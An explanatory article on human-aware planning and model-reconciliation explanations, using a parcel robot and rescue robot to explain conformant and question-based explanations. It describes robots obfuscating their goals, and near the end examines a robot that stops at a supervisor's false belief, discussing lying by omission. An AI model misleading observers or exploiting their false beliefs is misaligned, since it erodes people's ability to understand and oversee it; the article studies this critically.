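# Explaining and Acting for Observers Whose Expectations Are Uncertain or Differ

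## Plans, expectations and explanations: the basic ideas

Human-aware planning is the area of artificial intelligence that deals with agents, either robots or programs, that take account of what people believe about them when choosing actions. It grew out of automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, usually with as little time or effort as possible. An agent can find the best sequence and still baffle the people watching it, because they understand the task differently. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems mostly justified their plans in terms of their own knowledge, and called this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may be enough for a developer who knows how the system works, but most other people understand the agent's task differently, and an explanation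 has to start from their understanding.

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading dock to a laboratory. The trip takes four minutes by the corridor and ten through the atrium. Rubble now blocks the corridor. The robot's map shows the rubble, but its supervisor's floor plan does not, so when the robot turns towards the atrium, she thinks it is wasting six minutes.

A planning model is a full description of such a task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives it five parts: the facts that can be true or false ("the corridor is clear"), the actions, the initial state, the goal and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To drive down the corridor, the robot must be at the dock and the corridor must be clear. Afterwards, the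 robot is at the laboratory and no longer at the dock. A plan is valid if its actions lead from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. In the robot's planning model the corridor plan is not valid, so the ten-minute plan is optimal.

The human model is what the supervisor believes the robot's planning model to be. Here it differs from the robot's model in a single fact, which is enough to make a four-minute plan optimal. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) points out that the human model is the agent's own approximation, a copy of its planning model altered to fit what the person seems to believe. Nobody has to assume that people hold formal descriptions in their heads. The two models can differ in the map, in what an action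 requires or costs, or even in the goal.

### Explaining the plan or changing it

The robot can keep its plan and correct the supervisor's beliefs until the plan looks right to her. This is model reconciliation. Write H for the human model, π for a plan that is optimal in the agent's own planning model, and E for a set of model updates, each of them one correction such as "the corridor is blocked". The agent looks for an E such that

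cost(π, H + E) = mincost(H + E)

where mincost is the cost of the cheapest valid plan in the corrected human model. Before the explanation the supervisor compares ten minutes with four. After it, both sides of the equation are ten. Each update must also agree with the agent's planning model, which rules out invented reasons. It does not rule out mistaken ones, since the robot's map may itself be wrong.

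If the supervisor asks "why not the corridor?", the corridor plan is her foil, the alternative she has in mind. To answer that question, the agent only needs to show that its plan is no worse than the foil. The condition above is stricter and covers any foil she could raise. It also assumes that she can find the best plan in her own model as well as the agent could, which is plausible for a floor plan but much less so for a factory schedule.

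Alternatively, the robot can do what she expects. Explicability is the degree to which behaviour matches an observer's expectations, and researchers often measure it by how much more the plan costs, in the human model, than the best plan there. In her model, the atrium route takes six minutes longer than the best plan. The robot can do no better with the corridor completely blocked, because an explicable plan still has to work in the real building. But if the rubble only narrowed the corridor and the robot could creep through in fourteen minutes, it could take the route she expects, which would be four minutes slower than the atrium route. She might wonder why the robot was so slow, and she would still be mistaken about the corridor.

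In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati weigh explaining against conforming. Their agent picks the plan and explanation that minimise the number of updates plus α times the plan's extra cost, provided the plan looks optimal to the person after the explanation. With the half-blocked corridor, explaining takes one update and adds no time, while conforming takes no updates but adds four minutes, which count as 4α. The robot therefore explains if α is above one quarter and drives slowly through the rubble if it is below. Someone still has to choose α, which weighs the robot's time against the supervisor's attention.

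### Showing a goal and hiding it

So far the supervisor has known where the robot is going. Suppose now that she knows about the rubble but not whether the parcel is for the laboratory or the archive, and that both routes follow the same path through the atrium for the first six minutes. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) clarify a confused vocabulary by distinguishing terms according to whether the observer knows the goal. Explicability assumes that the goal is known. Legibility is the degree to which behaviour lets an observer work out the goal early and correctly.

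A common legibility score, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates, is the probability the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the trip with more weight on the early part. If the supervisor starts at even odds, she stays at even odds for the first six minutes of the ordinary ten-minute route. A detour that keeps close to the laboratory's side of the atrium might take eleven minutes but make the goal clear to her after one. If the weights fall linearly to zero over the trip, the ordinary route scores 0.58 and the detour 0.91.

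To a colleague who already knows the destination, the same detour just looks odd. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, a 2026 work on robot motion, notes this tension: exaggerated movement can raise legibility while lowering predictability, which in that literature means agreement with what an observer expects given the goal. (Planning researchers tend to use "predictability" for something else, namely how few ways of finishing the plan an observer can still imagine.)

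Obfuscation is the reverse of legibility. A robot meant to hide its destination stays on the shared stretch for as long as possible, so that both rooms remain plausible, or moves towards the archive to suggest the wrong one. Like a legible robot, it needs to estimate what the observer will infer.

### The shortest explanation, and how it can come undone

The supervisor in the earlier example knows the destination and believes the corridor is clear. Suppose the map also has a basement passage, which takes seven minutes and needs an unlocked door and a working lift. The door is unlocked, but the lift is out of order. The supervisor wrongly believes that the door is locked and the lift works. Her model now differs from the robot's in three facts, which concern the corridor, the door and the lift.

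The robot could list all three, but in a larger task there might be hundreds. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of model updates that makes the plan optimal in the human model. Here it is the single update "the corridor is blocked". She already believes the basement door is locked, so once she learns that the corridor is blocked, the atrium is the best remaining route in her model.

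Chakraborti and colleagues find such explanations by searching through models rather than routes. The search starts from the human model and tries each single update that would bring it closer to the agent's. After each update, it solves the planning problem again to check whether the plan has become optimal. Correcting only the door or only the lift isn't enough, because the four-minute corridor remains in the model. Correcting the corridor makes the plan optimal, so the search stops. If no single update had worked, the search would have tried pairs and then all three together, so the first explanation it finds is always a shortest one. To save time, it first tries updates relevant to the agent's plan or to the plan the person expects.

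With n differences between the agent's model and the human's, there are up to 2ⁿ models to check, and each check requires solving a planning problem. In tests on BlocksWorld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, the search on one problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The team made the human models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's. How much the agent could leave unsaid depended on the domain. With ten deletions, the shortest explanation had two or three updates in BlocksWorld and one or two in a rover domain. With five deletions in a logistics domain, it had four or five, so the agent had to reveal nearly everything.

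A short explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more. Suppose the supervisor has accepted the point about the corridor and then learns that the basement door is unlocked. This is true and brings her beliefs closer to the robot's planning model, but she still believes that the lift works. She therefore sees a seven-minute route, and the atrium looks wasteful again. The original example, from the 2017 paper, is a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain the plan until the user learns that moving also requires crouching. The plan then seems to lack a step, because the user does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the body.

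An explanation is called monotonic if no further true information about the agent's planning model can undo it. On the map, a monotonic explanation takes two updates, one about the corridor and one about the lift, and learning about the door afterwards changes nothing. In the same BlocksWorld tests, requiring explanations to be monotonic increased their length from two or three updates to between three and five, but in the rover and logistics problems it added no updates.

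There is some evidence that people reason this way. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe a study in which participants watched a simulated robot cross a building and could ask for corrections to their floor map. Most of them correctly judged whether the robot's plans were valid and optimal. In a companion study, participants gave the explanations. When the experimenters asked them to give as little information as possible, most of what they offered matched the minimally complete explanation. However, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati report that people sometimes respond differently to formally equivalent explanations and seem to prefer those about the effects of actions.

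### One person whose model is unknown, and several whose models differ

In those studies the experimenters supplied the maps, so they knew what the explainee believed. A working robot rarely has that knowledge. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (January 2026) calls the assumption of a known human model unrealistic in its field, since nobody wants to describe everything they believe about the world to a machine. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) drops the human model altogether, on the grounds that it would be an estimate no one could verify. The work described below keeps the human model despite this serious objection, but lets the agent be unsure of it.

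Suppose the robot is sure the supervisor thinks the corridor is open, but has no information about what she believes about the basement. Four human models are then possible.

| Her beliefs about the basement | Route she expects after hearing that the corridor is blocked | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked, lift working | Atrium, 10 minutes | Corridor |
| Door locked, lift out of order | Atrium, 10 minutes | Corridor |
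| Door unlocked, lift out of order | Atrium, 10 minutes | Corridor |
| Door unlocked, lift working | Basement, 7 minutes | Corridor and lift |

If the robot guesses that she thinks the door is locked, it computes a one-update explanation that is correct for that guess. If she actually believes that the door is open and the lift works, the explanation fails, and she wonders why the robot ignores the basement. An explanation that mentions both the corridor and the lift succeeds in all four cases. Such an explanation is conformant, but in three of the cases it is longer than necessary.

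Now suppose there are two people, and we know what each believes. The supervisor thinks the corridor is open, the basement door is locked and the lift is working. The caretaker knows about the rubble and unlocked the basement door himself, but he has not heard about the lift. She therefore expects the route through the corridor, while he expects the one through the basement. The shortest explanation for her is about the corridor and the shortest for him is about the lift, and neither would help the other person.

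Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati extended the method to both situations in *Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) and developed it further in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (2018). They handle both situations with the same computation, which looks for one explanation that works in every model in a set of human models. They identify a different risk in each situation. If one person's model is uncertain, an explanation computed for a single guess may not work for that person. If several people are listening, explanations computed separately for each of them may be inconsistent, which can confuse the listeners and make them lose trust in the robot.

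The two cases also call for different remedies. A robot that is unsure what one person believes can ask her, or accept a small risk and ignore a very unlikely model. When it knows the beliefs of two people, it has nothing to ask, and it can't dismiss either model as unlikely, because each belongs to someone present. It can give each person a separate explanation, but it can't drive two routes at once, so tailoring doesn't help when the remedy is to act as people expect. Separate explanations are also safe only while the listeners don't share them. If the caretaker tells the supervisor that the basement door is open, the supervisor's explanation no longer accounts for the robot's route through the atrium.

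## One explanation that works for every model a person might hold

The robot that knew nothing of its supervisor's beliefs about the basement had to consider four possible models, few enough to list in a table. With twenty uncertain facts, it would have to consider more than a million. It would then need a compact way to represent the models and a way to check an explanation against all of them without going through them one at a time.

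### Writing down what the agent does not know

The compact description is an annotated model, which is an ordinary planning model with some conditions labelled "possible". The labelled conditions can be facts in the initial state, preconditions, effects or parts of the goal. An unlabelled condition appears in every model the person might have, while a labelled one appears in only some of them. Each labelled condition can be present or absent, so k of them represent 2ᵏ models. The label reflects the agent's uncertainty about which model the person has. Within any single model, an action always has the same effects.

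The idea comes from work on robots that are unsure about the world rather than about people. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do describe a robot whose gripper may have a fault. A faulty gripper can only lift light balls, so "the ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking one up. The gripper may also need cleaning, so "the ball is dirty" is a possible effect. Each of these may or may not apply, which gives four possible models of the same robot. In 2018 Sreedharan and colleagues used the same notation of possible preconditions and effects for what a person might believe about a robot.

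Each possible condition f comes with a probability p(f), the agent's estimate of how likely the person is to believe it. The likelihood of a whole model is a product:

P(M) = the product of p(f) for every possible condition that holds in M, times the product of 1 − p(f) for every one that does not

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to its supervisor believing the basement door is unlocked, and 0.9 to her believing the lift works. The model in which she believes both has a likelihood of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The other three models have likelihoods of 0.63 (door locked, lift working), 0.07 (door locked, lift out of order) and 0.03 (door unlocked, lift out of order).

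Multiplying like this is correct only if the beliefs are independent. Nguyen and colleagues assumed independence for practical reasons. Bayesian networks can represent correlations, but the modeller would have to supply much more information. The assumption is less realistic for beliefs than for gripper faults, because people often learn several things at once. Suppose the caretaker has put up a notice that the basement door is now unlocked and the lift is out of order, and there is an even chance that the supervisor has read it. She then has either both new beliefs or both old ones. Each belief has a probability of one half, so the formula gives a likelihood of one quarter to the model in which the door is unlocked and the lift works. She can't have that model, but it is the only one in which "the corridor is blocked" fails as an explanation, so the robot would add an unnecessary update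 about the lift. The formula can also underestimate the chance of failure. If she is equally likely to think that the basement is in normal use or that it is locked up with the lift switched off, the short explanation fails half the time, not a quarter.

Independence also allows models that make no sense. In the simplest planning languages, an action can require a fact to be true but can't require it to be false, so modellers often write opposites as separate facts. In a rescue scenario from 2017, Sreedharan and colleagues label both "the path is clear" and "the path has collapsed" as possible for the same stretch of building. The annotated model therefore covers a person who believes both, as well as one who believes neither.

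Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, avoid the assumption by attaching weights to logical formulas instead of probabilities to single facts. A heavy weight on "if the door is unlocked, the lift is out of order" makes any situation that violates the formula unlikely, as the notice example requires. But their explanations only have to raise the probability that the person gives to the conclusion, not succeed in every model. The agent also needs the weighted formulas beforehand, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how it would get them.

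### Robustness and the conformant explanation

With a likelihood for every model, the agent can say how safe an explanation is. The robustness of an explanation E for a plan π is

R(E) = the sum of P(M) over all possible models M in which cost(π, M + E) = mincost(M + E)

An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the models in which the plan looks optimal after the person accepts the explanation's updates. With the figures above, "the corridor is blocked" works in every model except the one with an unlocked door and a working lift, so its robustness is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Adding "the lift is out of order" raises it to 1.

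An explanation with R(E) = 1 is called a conformant explanation. The name comes from conformant planning, in which an agent that can't observe anything while acting needs a plan that reaches the goal from every starting state it considers possible. Here the agent gets no answer from the listener, and its explanation has to work for every model the listener might hold.

Requiring a robustness of exactly 1 has a practical advantage. As long as no p(f) is 0 or 1, the condition means "works in every possible model", and the probabilities no longer matter. Any lower figure depends heavily on them, and estimates of what somebody believes are seldom accurate enough for this calculation. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the same kind of sum to measure whether a plan will succeed, give an example with three possible conditions in which a plan succeeds in six of the eight models. At even odds its robustness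 is 0.75. If one precondition becomes 90% likely, the figure falls to 0.55, although neither the plan nor the set of models has changed.

The sum is also hard to compute. Nguyen and colleagues proved that finding the robustness of a plan is #P-complete even when all the models are equally likely, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. To compute the sum directly for an explanation, an agent would have to solve a planning problem in each model.

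A conformant explanation always exists. If the agent corrects every condition on which the person might be wrong, every possible model becomes the agent's own planning model, where the plan is optimal by assumption. The goal is to find the shortest explanation that works. Finding a minimally complete explanation for each model and pooling the results doesn't reliably achieve this, because a correction that one model needs, although true, may invalidate the explanation in another.

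### Two models in place of 2ᵏ

Sreedharan and colleagues avoid working through the large number of possible models by building only two. The most permissive, M_max, resolves every uncertainty so that the goal is as easy as possible to reach, while the most restrictive, M_min, makes it as hard as possible.

| Possible conditions | In M_max | In M_min |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the initial state | All true | All false |
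| Preconditions of actions | None apply | All apply |
| Effects that make a fact true | All happen | None happen |
| Effects that make a fact false | None happen | All happen |
| Parts of the goal | None required | All required |

For the supervisor, M_max has an unlocked door and a working lift, while M_min has a locked door and a broken lift. The corridor is clear in both because the robot is sure she believes it is clear.

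The central result is that if a plan is optimal in M_max and valid in M_min, it is optimal in every possible model. Sreedharan and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short.

It starts from the observation that a plan valid in one model stays valid if the model becomes more permissive. When the plan runs in both models, every fact that is true in the stricter model at the start is also true in the permissive one. If this still holds before an action, the action can run in the permissive model, because it has no extra preconditions there. The action also makes at least the same facts true there and no additional facts false, so the condition still holds afterward. It therefore holds at the end of the plan, and because the permissive model has no extra goals, the plan meets its goals there too.

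Now take any possible model M, and let π be the agent's plan.

- π is valid in M_min, and M is at least as permissive as M_min, so π is valid in M.
- Let ρ be any other plan that is valid in M. Since M_max is at least as permissive as M, ρ is valid in M_max too. π is optimal in M_max, so π costs no more than ρ.

No valid plan in M is therefore cheaper than π, which makes π optimal in M.

The converse also holds for the full set of 2ᵏ models. M_max and M_min both belong to that set, since one way of settling the k labels gives M_max and the opposite way gives M_min. A plan that is optimal in every model must therefore be optimal in these two, and a plan has to be valid to be optimal. So the agent never rejects an explanation that would have worked in every model. This guarantee no longer holds if the real set is smaller. In the example of the notice, M_max combines an unlocked door with a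 working lift, and the supervisor can't believe both, whether or not she has read the notice. An explanation that passes the test still works for her, but the robot may reject a shorter one that would also have worked. The same can happen when the models belong to several known listeners and none of them holds M_max.

Models in which a path is both clear and collapsed cause the same trouble. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and say that the reconciliation process will handle them. The proof still holds, since it doesn't require the facts to be consistent. But an inconsistent M_max may allow low-cost plans that no listener would think of, and the explanation then has to rule them out.

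The proof also needs every action to have the same cost in every model. Sreedharan and colleagues set aside uncertainty about costs in a footnote to the 2017 paper, and it isn't obvious how the method could include it. Suppose the robot doesn't know how slow its supervisor thinks each stretch of the building is. A model in which every stretch is fast would not be most permissive in the sense the proof requires, because it would speed up the robot's own plan as well as the alternatives. The robot's plan could be the best one when every stretch is fast but a poor one when only its own route is slow.

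Within these bounds, the agent saves a lot of computation. However many models there are, it solves one planning problem, to find the cost of the best plan in M_max, and then runs its own plan once in M_min. The second step takes little computation because the agent only goes through the plan's actions in order.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

The agent can use the two-model test to check whether a given set of updates works. To find the shortest set that works, Sreedharan and colleagues adapted the search through models that they had used for a single known human model. They call the new version MEGA*-Conformant, where MEGA stands for "Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm".

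1. Start a queue that contains one entry: the pair M_min and M_max, with no updates.
2. Take out the entry with the fewest updates so far.
3. Check whether the plan is optimal in its M_max and valid in its M_min. If it is, return the updates and stop.
4. Otherwise, list every condition on which the agent's planning model differs from either member of the pair. For each one, correct it in both members and add the new pair to the queue, unless the search has already seen it. Go back to step 2.

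The agent builds M_max and M_min only once. An update corrects a condition in the same way in every possible model, so applying it to M_max and M_min gives the extremes of the corrected set. If one of the two already matches the agent's model on that condition, the update leaves it unchanged.

On the map, the search first compares the ten-minute atrium route with the four-minute corridor in M_max, and the test fails. It then has three differences to try correcting: the corridor is clear in both models but blocked in reality, the lift works only in M_max, and the door is locked only in M_min. Correcting only the corridor leaves the faster seven-minute basement route in M_max, and correcting only the lift or only the door leaves the corridor. Correcting both the corridor and the lift leaves nothing faster than the atrium in M_max, and the atrium route is valid in M_min, so the search returns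 "the corridor is blocked" and "the lift is out of order". The table in the previous section gave the same answer, but the search reached it without checking the two models in between.

M_min made no difference here because the robot was sure that its supervisor thought the atrium was open. If the robot were unsure, the atrium would be closed in M_min, the plan would fail there, and the explanation would need a third update, "the atrium is open". The published pseudocode has an error that would matter in that case. In the line that adds missing conditions, the search tries only conditions absent from both M_min and M_max. "The atrium is open" is absent from M_min but present in M_max, so a program that followed the line literally would never offer that update or find an explanation. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, which is to consider differences from either model.

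A conformant explanation can include superfluous updates, which tell a person something they already believe. If the supervisor knows about the lift, the second update tells her nothing new. A partial remedy is to penalize updates about possible conditions more than updates about known ones, so that the search favors corrections the person is certain to need. Sometimes no explanation can be built from those corrections alone. On the map, only an update about the basement can rule out the basement, and the robot isn't sure what the supervisor believes about any of it.

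### A rescue robot and sixteen possible models

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot in a damaged building. The robot is at a point called P1 and has to collect data at P5, while a human commander outside follows its progress on a map that may be out of date. The robot knows that she understands the goal. It is unsure about four of her beliefs:

- whether the path from P1 to P9 is clear
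- whether the path from P4 to P5 is clear
- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether the robot needs its hands to clear rubble

Four uncertain beliefs make sixteen possible models. The search returns three updates: the robot can't use its hands, clearing a passage requires working hands, and the path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

The robot has to give both updates about hands to stop the commander from expecting it to dig its way through. In the most permissive model, the robot has working hands and could clear rubble even without them. If it says only that its hands don't work, she may still think it can clear the rubble some other way, and if it says only that clearing rubble takes hands, she may still think its hands work. The explanation leaves out the path from P4 to P5, so the robot's plan must be optimal whether or not she thinks that path is open. The three updates reduce her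 sixteen possible models to two, which differ only on that path, and the robot has no reason to find out which one she holds.

The commander already knew that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, so she didn't need that update. It was included because the explanation had to be chosen without knowing what she believed.

The published example has two inconsistencies. According to the text, the commander falsely believes that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable, but the robot tells her in its explanation that the path is not clear. If the explanation is right, her belief was correct and this update was also unnecessary, so a robot that knew her model would have needed only one update, about its hands. The program's output also labels the belief about the robot's hands as known, although the text lists it among the four uncertain ones. Neither inconsistency affects the method, but the example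 is better as an illustration than as evidence of how many updates a typical explanation needs.

### How much time the two-model test saves

Sreedharan and colleagues compared the conformant search with a simpler procedure that finds a minimally complete explanation for each possible model separately.

| Possible models | Conformant search | Separate search for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.11 seconds | 10.95 seconds |
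| 4 | 37.01 seconds | 41.71 seconds |
| 8 | 117.26 seconds | 195.81 seconds |
| 16 | 291.88 seconds | 936.30 seconds |

With two models there is nothing to gain, since M_max and M_min are the whole set. With sixteen, the conformant search is about 3.2 times as fast as the separate searches. But each doubling of the number of models still multiplied its running time by between 2.5 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 4.8 for the separate searches. This is probably because an extra uncertain condition not only doubles the number of models but can also add a difference that the search has to consider, alone and in combination with all the others. The two-model test makes each step faster without reducing the number of steps.

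The table understates the benefit in one respect, because the separate searches produce up to sixteen explanations and the robot would still need to find one that works for every model. A more demanding comparison would have been a single search that checks each candidate explanation against all sixteen models in turn. The figures are also weak evidence, because Sreedharan and colleagues don't report which planning domain the figures come from or how many problems they cover.

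Their 2021 article better shows how much the search time varies. It covers thirty problems from three standard planning domains, each with three possible conditions and hence eight models. The conformant search took between 1.64 seconds and 29 minutes on a 12-core workstation, and the slowest cases were all in the logistics domain. Those cases would take too long for a supervisor who wants to know why the robot has just turned left.

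Most of that time goes into checking optimality. Each candidate set of updates requires finding an optimal plan for the corrected M_max, which is difficult even in a single model. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) shows that when the human model is known exactly, deciding whether there is an explanation with a given number of updates is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The problem is this difficult because even if somebody guesses the right updates, checking the guess means ruling out every plan better than the one being explained.

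Uncertainty about the person's model does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. With the two-model test, the problem is to decide whether some set of updates makes the plan valid in M_min and leaves no lower-cost plan in M_max. This has the same form as the problem for one known model, with one easy check added. So the exponential number of models is not the main obstacle, and a faster method for one known model might well work for many possible models.

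Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, seek a faster method than the blind search through sets of updates that they say most systems still use. They translate the problem into a contest between two planners. A leader chooses the updates and carries out the agent's plan, and a follower then tries to show that the plan fails or that a lower-cost one exists. If the follower can do neither, the updates are a valid explanation. In their preliminary results, this translation did better than the alternative they tried, which uses actions with several possible outcomes. They consider only a single known human model, but their translation already keeps two copies of the situation, one for the leader's plan and one for the follower's search. In principle, the leader's copy could start from M_min and the follower's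 from M_max, which would turn the contest into a test for conformant explanations.

### What the guarantee depends on

A robustness of 1 means that the explanation works for every model on the robot's list, but the list may not include the supervisor's actual model. If she believes there is a service tunnel that the robot doesn't know about, no model on the list contains it. The robot then calculates that R(E) = 1 and gives its explanation, but she still asks why it isn't using the tunnel.

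The obvious precaution is to label more conditions as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent that knows nothing about the person's model except the names of the actions they might expect could treat every fact as a possible precondition and effect of every action. But actions in M_max would then need almost nothing and achieve almost everything, and the explanation would have to correct so much that it would come close to stating the agent's entire planning model. The researchers would prefer the agent to learn an annotated model from experience with the person, although they concede that it is unrealistic to expect a large collection of example plans to learn from. Their 2018 experiments skip this step and start with an annotated model built to contain the true one.

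The person must also accept every update. The formalism treats an update as an operation on a set, so once the agent says that the corridor is blocked, it is blocked in the person's model. People don't always accept what they are told, particularly when it conflicts with something else they believe. Vasileiou and colleagues give an abstract example in which the agent explains b by saying that a is true and that a implies b. A listener who accepted both statements would be certain of b. But this listener believes c, and she also believes that a and c can't both be true, so she gives the two statements together a probability of only 0.09. That probability rises to 0.5 if the agent also tells her that a and c can both be true. A conformant explanation doesn't account for this resistance, so the first two statements would count as a complete success in her model even though she thinks they are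 probably not both true.

The optimality condition assumes that the person plans at least as well as the agent. If she is a worse planner, the explanation may be too long, because it rules out efficient plans that would never have occurred to her. It may also leave her unconvinced, since she can't see for herself that no better plan remains. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition so that the plan only has to come within a fixed margin of the best one. That would allow for a listener who is satisfied with a nearly optimal plan, but it would not help one who mistakenly thinks an impossible plan would work.

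No study has tested this directly with people. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues left conformant explanations out of their user studies because, they argued, these have the same properties as minimally complete ones and differ only in how the agent estimates the human model. The formal guarantee is the same, but conformant explanations can include superfluous updates, which a minimally complete explanation for a known model never contains. They also warn that redundant information can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot. The studies could have tested whether it does, and how much of it listeners will tolerate.

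The group that developed conformant explanations has acknowledged that they can be long. According to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), an agent that works with a set of possible models must either give the person a lot of information to cover the whole set or ask many questions to find out which model the person holds.

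## Asking the person questions to narrow the possibilities

A conformant explanation is long because it covers beliefs that the robot's supervisor may not hold. If she is there to answer, the robot can ask her what she believes. In the map example, it could tell her that the corridor is blocked and then ask whether she thinks the lift works. If she says no, the explanation is complete, and the robot hasn't told her anything she already knew.

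Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation. It is a policy, a rule that specifies the robot's next step in every state of its uncertainty, which is represented by the pair M_min and M_max. Each step is either a model update or a question about one possible condition. When the person answers a question, the robot sets that condition in both models to match the person's belief. The conversation ends when the pair passes the two-model test.

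The easiest way to build such a policy is to take a conformant explanation and turn each update about an uncertain condition into a question. The robot then gives the correction only if the answer shows that the supervisor needs it. This spares her unnecessary updates, but it doesn't shorten the conversation. In the exchange about the lift, she gets two messages if she knows it is out of order and three if she doesn't, while the conformant explanation always has two. To send fewer messages, the robot has to find questions that make several updates unnecessary.

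### Searching over questions and answers

Suppose the corridor and the basement both lie behind a gate near the dock. The gate is unlocked, but the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor thinks so. If she believes it is locked, both shortcuts are closed in her model and the atrium already looks like the best route. If she believes it is unlocked, the robot has to tell her about the corridor and the lift.

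Sreedharan and colleagues look for good policies with AO*, a standard search method for problems in which the searcher controls some steps but not others. It builds a tree in which an update is an OR branch, since the robot can choose whichever update it likes. A question is an AND branch, because the robot doesn't control the answer and must be able to continue after either one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the procedure more fully in their 2021 article:

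1. Start with the pair of models that represents the robot's current uncertainty.
2. Follow the best partial policy so far to a point that the search has not yet developed, and add the updates and questions available there.
3. Apply the two-model test to each new pair. If the pair passes, label it a success and give it a value of 0.
4. Work back up the tree, giving each point the value of its best option plus 1 for the message. A question counts as a success only if both answers lead to one.
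5. Stop when the starting point is a success.

The search can't go in circles, because every update brings the models closer to the agent's and every question removes an uncertainty.

The difficulty is in step 4, where the search must assign a value to a question. Ordinary AO* adds the values of the two branches. At the gate, one answer leaves nothing to explain and the other leaves two updates, so asking has a value of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Giving the two updates without asking has a value of 2. The search therefore never selects the question, even though one question might have ended the conversation.

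To bring out such short branches, Sreedharan and colleagues discount the longer one. If a and b are the values of the two branches, the new rule is

value of a question = 1 + min(a, b) + γ × max(a, b)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is ordinary AO*. With γ = 0.4, the figure used in their experiments, asking about the gate has a value of 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the robot asks. More generally, if one answer ends the conversation and the other leaves c updates to give, the rule favors asking when c is greater than 1/(1 − γ). At 0.4, that means two updates or more.

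Ordinary AO* finds the policy with the lowest total over all its branches, but for other values of γ the search is not guaranteed to find it. With γ = 0, the search looks only at the shorter branch, however long the other one is.

Neither rule measures how much the person will hear. The ordinary sum counts both branches, although a conversation follows only one. The discounted rule favors the shorter branch even when that branch is very unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the supervisor thinks the gate is locked, asking leads to 2.8 messages on average and the conformant explanation takes two, but with γ = 0.4 the robot still asks. It would be more natural to weight each branch by its probability, which an annotated model already provides.

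### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Both the conformant and the conditional search can be slow, so Sreedharan and colleagues offer an anytime variant that finds an explanation sooner, though not necessarily the shortest one. The robot follows one line of possibilities to the end before trying another, assuming an answer whenever it reaches an uncertain condition. Once the plan passes the two-model test, the robot asks the person whether its assumptions are correct. If they all are, it gives the explanation. Otherwise it discards every line that conflicts with her answers and resumes the search.

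At the gate, the robot might assume that the supervisor thinks the gate is locked, find that nothing needs explaining, and ask her whether she does think so. If she says it is unlocked, the robot might add the update about the corridor, assume that she knows about the lift, and ask about that. The robot doesn't have to plan for both answers before asking, and in the 2018 experiments this method was usually the fastest of the three. But if it keeps guessing wrong, it has to ask several questions in a row.

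The answers in those experiments came from a stored copy of the human model, so the results don't show whether people would rather answer a question than hear something they already know.

### Stopping at a false belief

The robot's best outcome at the gate is that the supervisor is wrong. She says the gate is locked, the robot stops, and she continues to believe that the gate is locked and the corridor is clear.

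The example reflects a more general pattern. Suppose the robot can either ask what the person believes about a fact or tell them the truth about it, and each counts as one message. If believing the truth leads to the shorter explanation, the robot might as well state it, because stating it ensures the person believes it, while asking only reveals whether they already do. Asking is better only when a false belief would make the explanation shorter.

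The published example obscures the fact that a question can itself inform the person. A robot asks its commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" She says yes, and the robot concludes that no further explanation is necessary. But anyone who hears that question learns that the path has collapsed, so asking it has the same effect as an update, even though the formalism treats questions as leaving the person's beliefs unchanged.

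Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could be seen as lying by omission if it exploits gaps in a person's knowledge to keep its explanation short. They reply that people also select which of many possible reasons to mention.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, define a lie of omission more strictly. The agent must deny part of its own model, for example by claiming there is no door where it knows there is one. By this definition, the robot at the gate isn't lying. They call using questions to find and exploit gaps "worrisome, though perfectly legitimate" by the usual standards for explanations. They also point out that somebody would have to program outright deception deliberately, while omissions follow from the search for short explanations.

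The comparison with human selection is only partly convincing, because a person who leaves out unimportant reasons still gives a true one, while the robot at the gate gives none. The supervisor accepts its route for a reason the robot considers false, and because she has just stated that reason aloud, she might easily take the robot's silence for agreement. Still, calling every omission a lie would be excessive, since the robot does no harm by not mentioning the lift to somebody who will never use the basement.

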